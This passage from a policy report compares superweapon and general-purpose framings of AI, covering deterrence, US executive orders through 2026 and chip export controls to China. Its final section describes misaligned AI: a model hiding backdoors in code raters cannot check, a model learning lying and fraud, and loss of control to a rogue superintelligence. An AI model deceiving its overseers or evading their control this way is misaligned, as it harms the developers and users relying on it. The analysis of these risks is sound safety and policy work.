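Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would back down.

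| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not seriously delay American AI | 28% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The third outcome might mean war, or it might mean that the United States carries on in better-protected data centres. It is about two-thirds as likely as the outcome MAIM's supporters want. The numbers are one person's judgement, and Delaney warns that they depend on each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight back. Even so, the estimates show that someone can find each step of the argument more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

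### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

Supporters of MAIM want data centres to remain easy to attack. Delaney writes that the centres should also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and would not need to use missiles. Supporters of an American race would instead protect data centres, prepare to spread training across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this combination risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

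Mazarr would protect data centres for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one country total control. He therefore wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, stay roughly level, and make their societies more resilient. He argues that MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

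A rival would find it hard to tell Mazarr's precautions from preparations for a secret sprint, since both involve hiding and hardening data centres. His plan also depends on his forecast that neither country will leap ahead. If one did, the other would have to choose between breaking its promise not to attack and accepting defeat.

Delaney recommends research on verification whichever strategy a government prefers. A reliable way to check what a data centre is doing would help with the problem that sank the Baruch Plan, because neither side would have to disarm on trust. It would also make mistaken sabotage less likely under MAIM, and it would let a country that hardens its data centres show that it is not secretly building superintelligence in them.

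## How have US official documents framed AI since 2018?

US governments have never settled on one of these strategies. Since 2018 their documents have often described AI as a race, but most of the instructions in them concern research, adoption and, more recently, data centres. The documents also differ in authority. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. A strategy sets out what officials intend to do. A commission only advises, and new money has to come from Congress.

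### Repairing helicopters, 2018 to 2021

The Defense Department wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. Officials expected AI to transform every industry and to affect every part of the department, including healthcare and recruitment. Early jobs for the department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center included predicting when helicopters would need repairs and helping with disaster relief. Officials warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI, but they mainly feared that the American armed forces would adopt it too slowly and end up with obsolete equipment.

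President Donald Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order, the day before the summary came out. He expected AI to bring economic growth, security and a better quality of life. He told agencies to make AI a research priority, open more of their data and computing power to researchers, train workers and help write technical standards. The order provided no new funding.

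Congress had meanwhile set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that AI was unlike a stealth bomber or the race to the moon, and was "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". But it described AI using Thomas Edison's phrase for electricity, "a field of fields".

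The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mixed the two framings in its recommendations. It called for the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025 and for federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. It also called for American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, which is closer to how a government treats a weapon. Congress never came near the $32 billion, but in 2022 it provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories.

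### Promise and peril, 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 described AI as having potential for "both promise and peril". Most of the order dealt with problems that any widely used technology might cause, in areas such as consumer protection, hiring and competition. One part treated the most capable models as potentially dangerous, and used the Defense Production Act to make companies report any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations. Companies also had to tell the government how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

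A year later, Biden sent a memorandum on AI to the national security agencies. He told the intelligence services to prioritize tracking foreign attempts to spy on American AI companies. He also told the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test whether new models could help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. But Biden also wanted agencies to hire AI experts and buy AI systems faster, and warned that the country would otherwise lose ground to its competitors.

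Biden's officials therefore came closer than their predecessors to a nonproliferation framing, but they did not claim that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Trump cancelled the 2023 order, which contained their reporting rule, on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### A Manhattan Project on paper

The clearest official statement of the superweapon framing came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI.

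The commission's recommendation was not binding. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the AI industry a "DX" rating, which gives a programme priority when suppliers cannot fill every order. The original Manhattan Project also hired private contractors, but the government owned the main plants and the bombs. Under the commission's plan, companies could have kept both the data centres and the models.

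Energy Secretary Chris Wright took up the comparison with the Manhattan Project in early 2025, when he said that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". He was speaking at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original project enriched uranium. That July his department chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge, where private companies could build data centres and power plants. This made the department a landlord to the AI industry, with far less control over the companies than General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had over his contractors.

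### Dominance and adoption in 2025

Trump's return to office changed the language of US AI policy more than the instructions to officials. His order of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it US policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He told officials to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

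The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan compares the contest over AI to the space race, and AI's benefits to "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". But it identifies the main obstacle as often being slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, which is close to Ding's view. It proposes trial sites where companies could test AI under lighter rules. It also encourages open-weight models, a policy that would be hard to justify if AI were a superweapon.

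In its more guarded passages, the plan called on the government to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological weapons, and to build secure data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan appeared, including one that set up a programme to export American AI, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*.

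The Manhattan Project comparison entered an executive order on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He began the order by declaring that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The project is a research service for which the Energy Department must combine federal scientific data with its laboratories' supercomputers, train models for science, and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 120 days to catalogue suitable data, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The administration hoped for advances in materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy.

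Genesis is closest to the superweapon argument in its aim of automating research, but that research is mostly in sciences other than AI, so it would not by itself start an intelligence explosion. Its budget is also much smaller than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. By September 2026 the government had announced more than $5 billion for Genesis, according to a White House statement reported in Russian by 1news.az's *Белый дом*. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

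The National Security Strategy of December 2025 devotes little space to AI. It lists AI, along with quantum computing and autonomous systems, among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power". It also calls for American AI technology and standards to "drive the world forward", which depends on other countries using American products.

Later that month Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he wrote that leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". In practice the order was aimed at American states, because Trump thought a patchwork of state rules would slow companies down. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

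### Artificial intelligence becomes "Super Intelligence"

In 2026 Trump's administration began to pay more attention to dangerous AI capabilities. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump boasted of cutting regulation but added that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations". The order asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

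On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he describes "a new technological revolution" and expects benefits in science, medicine and nearly everything else people do. He does not mention China or war. The newspaper attributes the change partly to public relations and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

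Until someone replaces the definition, the new name, "Super Intelligence", means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, not AI that is much better than people. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include software that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Readers of American documents from this period have to check whether "Super Intelligence" means a possible future superweapon or the software agencies already use.

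Trump was less ambiguous when he spoke about the order. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the White House that day, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. His remarks express the superweapon framing, although he did not say what the winner would win.

At the same event, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. They also promised internal checks, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only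 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It includes no government auditor or common way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The government would probably not let these companies choose their own auditors if it thought they were about to build a decisive weapon.

Four days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The two positions are compatible if the dialogue is only for avoiding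 accidents, just as Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after setting up a hotline in 1963.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In a Truth Social post on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which was to coordinate the government's efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes him describing the technology as "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Gândul's *Trump înființează Super Intelligence Force* gives a longer version of the quote in Romanian translation, in which he attributes the comparison to "many" people and puts AI above the two combined.

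The comparisons with industrialization and the internet both liken AI to general-purpose technologies, and neither fits a winner-take-all contest. Britain lost its early lead in industry. The internet began as an American military research project, but companies in many countries, including China, made fortunes from it.

Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, is the Director of National Intelligence and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which seems to favour the superweapon framing. But he spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. His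 deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump also wants the Force to consult consumers and religious organisations, which had no say in the Manhattan Project.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. Its charter covers dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming and water supplies, as well as possible harm from too much regulation. At its first meeting, in mid-October, members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Democratic Representative Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised the Force, so it had no durable strategy.

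The Justice Department has since created its own task force, announced on 5 November. It will coordinate cases against foreign states, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It takes over the work of an AI task force that the attorney general announced in January 2026.

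### Did the framing change?

The most dramatic comparisons have mostly appeared where they committed the government to least.

| Document | Comparison or slogan | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department strategy, 2018 | AI will transform every industry | Guidance inside the department |
| Executive order, 2019 | American leadership | Binding on agencies |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Edison on electricity | Advice |
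| Executive order, 2023 | Promise and peril | Binding on agencies, and on developers of the largest models, until January 2025 |
| National security memorandum, 2024 | Losing ground to competitors | Binding on national security agencies |
| US-China commission, 2024 | Manhattan Project | Advice |
| Executive order, January 2025 | Global AI dominance | Binding on agencies |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Space race and industrial revolution | Recommendations to agencies |
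| Genesis Mission order, 2025 | Manhattan Project | Binding on the Energy Department, for scientific research |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Technologies that decide military power | Statement of policy |
| Executive order, June 2026 | New national security considerations | Binding on agencies; a request to companies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | "Morally binding" | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Industrial Revolution and internet | Advice to the president |

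Both framings have been present since 2018. That year the Pentagon worried about Chinese military AI while working on AI for helicopter maintenance, and in 2025 Trump's officials promised to win the AI race while complaining that large companies adopted AI too slowly. The stated goal became more competitive, from "leadership" in 2019 to "dominance" in 2025. A reader of the speeches alone might conclude that the United States had moved from the general-purpose technology framing to the superweapon framing.

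The executive orders do not match the rhetoric about a race. Apart from export controls on chips, the most weapon-like measure was the Biden administration's reporting rule, though that administration talked much less about winning. The Trump administration, which compared AI to the Manhattan Project, cancelled the rule and encouraged open-weight models. If officials believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, they would probably track who was training the largest models and try to stop rivals from getting the results. Instead, they have used race language mainly to justify building data centres quickly and regulating companies lightly.

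A government can believe that AGI will be a decisive weapon and still think private companies will build it sooner if left alone. Trump's policy is consistent with that belief, and secret programmes would not appear in public documents. But officials who believe this should worry more about theft and sabotage as the models improve, so their security measures are better evidence of what they believe than their slogans.

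US policy has moved somewhat in that direction in 2026. Trump asked for early access to new models in June, and the Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. If Clayton recommends such a requirement and Congress agrees, American AI companies will again have to report to the government, this time under a law, which a new president could not revoke on taking office.

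## Why do the two framings disagree about exporting AI chips?

Export controls on chips have lasted much longer than Biden's reporting rule. Since 2025, the US government has also tried to sell American AI to as much of the world as it can. The two policies rest on different ideas about where the advantage from AI comes from, and they conflict most sharply over chips for China.

### The case for denial and the case for export

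Supporters of denying chips to rivals start from the amount of compute a frontier model needs. "Developing advanced AI systems requires large volumes of advanced chips," Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in October 2024 (Boston Global Forum, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). The few companies that make those chips rely on American technology, so Washington can influence who gets them. A rival with fewer chips trains weaker models, runs fewer experiments and, in an intelligence explosion, has fewer artificial researchers. If the resulting lead might prove decisive, it is worth billions of dollars in lost sales.

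Supporters of full-stack export want American companies to sell chips, models, cloud services and applications abroad as one package, so that others build on them. Developers write software for the chips they have, and switching later is slow and expensive. Supporters argue that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips. Huawei could then spend the income on better chips and sell its own package to other countries.

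Both sides could be right, because the benefits of denying China chips come before the drawbacks. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that export controls had slowed China's AI in the near term but might speed up its chip industry later (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Someone who expects AGI within two or three years should accept that tradeoff, but someone who expects AI to spread over decades should be much more wary of it.

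The best-known advocates on both sides have money at stake. In January 2026 Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia would earn more without the controls. Neither man's interest makes his argument wrong, but the evidence for it needs to come from other sources.

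Amodei's comparison fits the superweapon framing, though a chip is more like the machinery for making a bomb than the bomb itself. The buyer still needs electricity, data and skilled researchers to build AGI, and might use the chip for something else, such as recommending videos.

### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

The policy of denial took shape in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as prevent it from buying weapons.

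Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, limited China's ability to buy or make certain advanced chips. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the limits by citing the chips' military uses. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in December 2024. By then the aim had widened. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI itself.

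In January 2025 BIS went further in two rules. In one, on chip factories, it warned that frontier models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction (Federal Register, 2025). The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and restricted the export of some model weights. Despite its name, the rule was meant to control where chips went, not to encourage wide use of AI.

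The Diffusion Rule angered chip companies and allied governments, and in May 2025 Trump's officials said they would not enforce it. They did not formally repeal it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

### The H20 and the export programme

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with limits on sales to China. It was most useful for inference (running a trained model). The US government banned its export in April 2025. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay against the controls, explains that the ban's supporters saw inference as the last part of AI hardware they could still restrict. They worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users and need to run for a long time.

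By July Nvidia had assurances that it could sell the H20 again. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the chip had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*.

That month Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications for schools or hospitals, and the government would help with financing and diplomacy. The order's stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The program was meant for friendly countries, so it did not require anyone to sell chips to China.

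Trump took that step separately. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but much better than the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its policy of normally refusing such sales with case-by-case review, which also covered a similar chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Financial Express lists the conditions:

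- Sales must not reduce the supply of chips for American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- Buyers must screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The chips enter the United States first and pay a 25% tariff there.

Under the 50% condition, China could receive up to a third of the two countries' combined purchases of a given type of chip. The limit would fall as American customers switched to newer models. According to ArcaMax, Trump wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", so the government now also had a financial interest in the sales.

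Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision in terms of full-stack export, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Many members of his own party spoke in terms of weapons instead. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China would probably overtake the United States in the "AI arms race" (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

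Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to adversaries as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2, including a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill also encourages exports to allies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Its sponsors evidently saw no conflict between denying chips to adversaries and selling the whole package to allies.

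David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". This argument concerns the president's freedom to bargain, and it would apply whether or not selling chips hurt Huawei.

### How many chips did China get?

On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November newspapers reported that the United States had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China. The two statements are compatible because Kessler was describing exports, while the newspapers were reporting approvals. The November figure comes from licensing records that Mast published on 19 November. It covers approvals for both Nvidia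 and AMD and doesn't show how many chips were delivered, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that many of the orders in the records are marked "not shipped".

| What the figure counts | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that the companies asked to sell to China | More than 3.4 million |
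| Chips that BIS approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might let in, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had each received | About 10,000 |

The last three figures come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* and rest on unnamed sources. The stockpile in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market a year earlier, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, or about 128,000 at half the price. Either most of the stockpile was still unsold, or the chips arrived by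 other routes, or the estimate is too high.

The records also weaken the claim that BIS vetted buyers strictly. BIS approved sales to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military. The listed address of another approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

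### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. After 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of American AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Companies there built data centres and sold computing power to Chinese customers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to US chips. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chips that BIS had approved for sale to Chinese companies could fill more than 1,100 data centres of that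 size.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed. Pressure had grown after Huang stepped down amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides remote computing to Chinese firms. In the same announcement, BIS promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

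Officials tried to do both with this rule. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. Microsoft could therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could. The exemption keeps the chips under American control while letting Malaysians use American services, though it may make Huawei's offer more attractive to a government that wants its own data centres.

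Samsung and TSMC immediately halted some shipments to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia also said that month that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless said that sales of older chips needed no further limits, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). At the end of November, the policy still allowed H200 exports to China, but Nvidia was not making them.

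### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chan thinks they did. Chinese companies cannot easily assemble the huge chip clusters that American companies use, and their best models still trail by several months or more. But he also points out that Chinese companies spend less. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers would probably have less compute than their American rivals even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

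After a classified briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees claimed a clearer success for the controls, which they said "have strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind this claim, and one of the chairmen, Mast, was already campaigning for tighter controls.

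Black-market prices are better evidence. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay that if Huawei's chips were just as good or if smugglers could meet the demand. The prices also show that some restricted chips get through.

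Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a nuisance or a major source of supply.

Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Chip controls do not stop this, since the developer only needs access to the better model. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes distillation as a way around China's shortage of compute. Chan agrees that distillation is a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only so far. He also credits Chinese researchers with real advances in making models cheaper to run.

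### Did the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. This shift is what we would expect if Huang is right. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000. Chan says Huawei has also made its chips easier to use with software written for Nvidia's, which makes switching easier.

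It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Chan thinks they made China's chip programme much more urgent, but Beijing had already set a goal in 2014 of leading the industry by 2030. Beijing has also held up large imports of the H200 and wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, so Huawei would have a protected market even if Washington sold freely. Chinese officials seem to agree with supporters of full-stack export that relying on American chips gives the United States power over China, so they try to avoid it.

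The argument about Huawei also depends on how many chips it can make. China's chip factories are the main bottleneck. The United States and its allies stop them from buying ASML's most advanced machines, so they use older ones that waste more chips and raise costs. While Chinese chips remain in short supply, withholding an Nvidia chip mostly leaves a Chinese company without one, and selling it adds to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. If China solves its manufacturing problems, each chip withheld could become a sale for Huawei, as Huang warned.

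Controls on chipmaking machines therefore matter to both sides. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS want the United States to restrict both chips and the machines that make them, because limits on manufacturing would hold back China's chip output for years. Supporters of chip exports could also favour restricting the machines, because Chinese companies would then have to keep buying from Nvidia. Trump's policy on the H200 was close to this in practice.

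### Why diffusion also needs chips

People who think AI's power comes from wide use do not have to support selling chips to China. Developers train a model once, but each use of it takes more compute, so a country that puts AI into its factories, hospitals and offices needs more inference chips as the number of users grows. Someone who accepts Ding's account of past industrial revolutions could conclude that the H20 ban hurt China more than limits on training did, because it made AI more expensive to use across the economy.

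China's demand for chips supports this. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia card that the rules still allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Chinese developers have also cut the compute each answer takes. Some store a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the memory they need, though using too few bits makes the model worse. Such methods reduce the effect of a chip shortage, but American companies can use many of them too.

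Denying China inference chips would be harder to justify as a military measure, since it would also slow ordinary businesses and hospitals. The Cairo Review essay criticizes American policymakers for ignoring the chips' civilian benefits. The November rule makes one small exception for the recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies.

Outside China, selling chips does not guarantee that people use American models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and they have overtaken American models in downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. An American chip in a data centre in Brazil or California may therefore run a Chinese model. Chan recommends that Washington offer American companies incentives to publish strong models of their own, which a chip export programme would not do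 by itself.

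## What does each framing imply about AI that escapes human control?

People arguing over chip exports assume that whoever builds a powerful AI system will also control it. That assumption would be false if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it acted against the intent of its developer or user. People who compare AGI to a bomb worry mostly about who gets it first, because a weapon's owner normally controls it. Those who compare AI to electricity expect accidents that engineers will gradually make rarer, because electricity has no aims.

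*AI National Security Scenarios* lists tyranny by one actor who controls AI and loss of control to a rogue superintelligence as separate dangers. Reducing one can increase the other. A country that races to build advanced AI may stop a rival from becoming the tyrant, but it has less time to test what it builds.

### Buying time with a lead

Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI before he wrote about a race with China. In chapter IIIc of *Situational Awareness*, "Superalignment", he calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and says that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk".

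Developers steer today's models partly by having people rate their behaviour and reinforcing what the raters like. This works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a language it invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code contained a backdoor, so nobody could train the system not to add one. He also imagines a model that learns by trial and error to run a profitable business. Lying and fraud can be profitable, so the model may learn to do both unless its developers can enforce limits on it.

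He expects researchers to muddle through because people can judge work more easily than they can produce it, AI assistants can point out suspicious lines of code, and automated researchers could work on alignment too. But in a fast intelligence explosion, less than a year might separate systems whose failures are embarrassing from systems whose failures are catastrophic.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over China could provide time for safety. He writes that the leader could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A two-year lead would make this possible, but a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He thinks a treaty is fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break it.

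The plan requires a lead longer than the delay. If Chinese companies were 6 to 12 months behind in 2025, a six-month delay would have used up half to all of the American lead. The leader would also have to give up time just when, under the superweapon framing, time is most valuable. Aschenbrenner himself predicts that armed forces will connect AI to critical systems, whatever people now promise, because holding back would mean domination by their adversaries. The same fear would discourage a government from pausing.

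OpenAI's record is not encouraging. Lee (2024) recalls in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's “situational awareness”* that both leaders of the superalignment team, on which Aschenbrenner had worked, left within days of each other, and that the company disbanded the team shortly afterwards. A government with a secure lead might behave differently, but this is untested.

### Misalignment as an engineering problem

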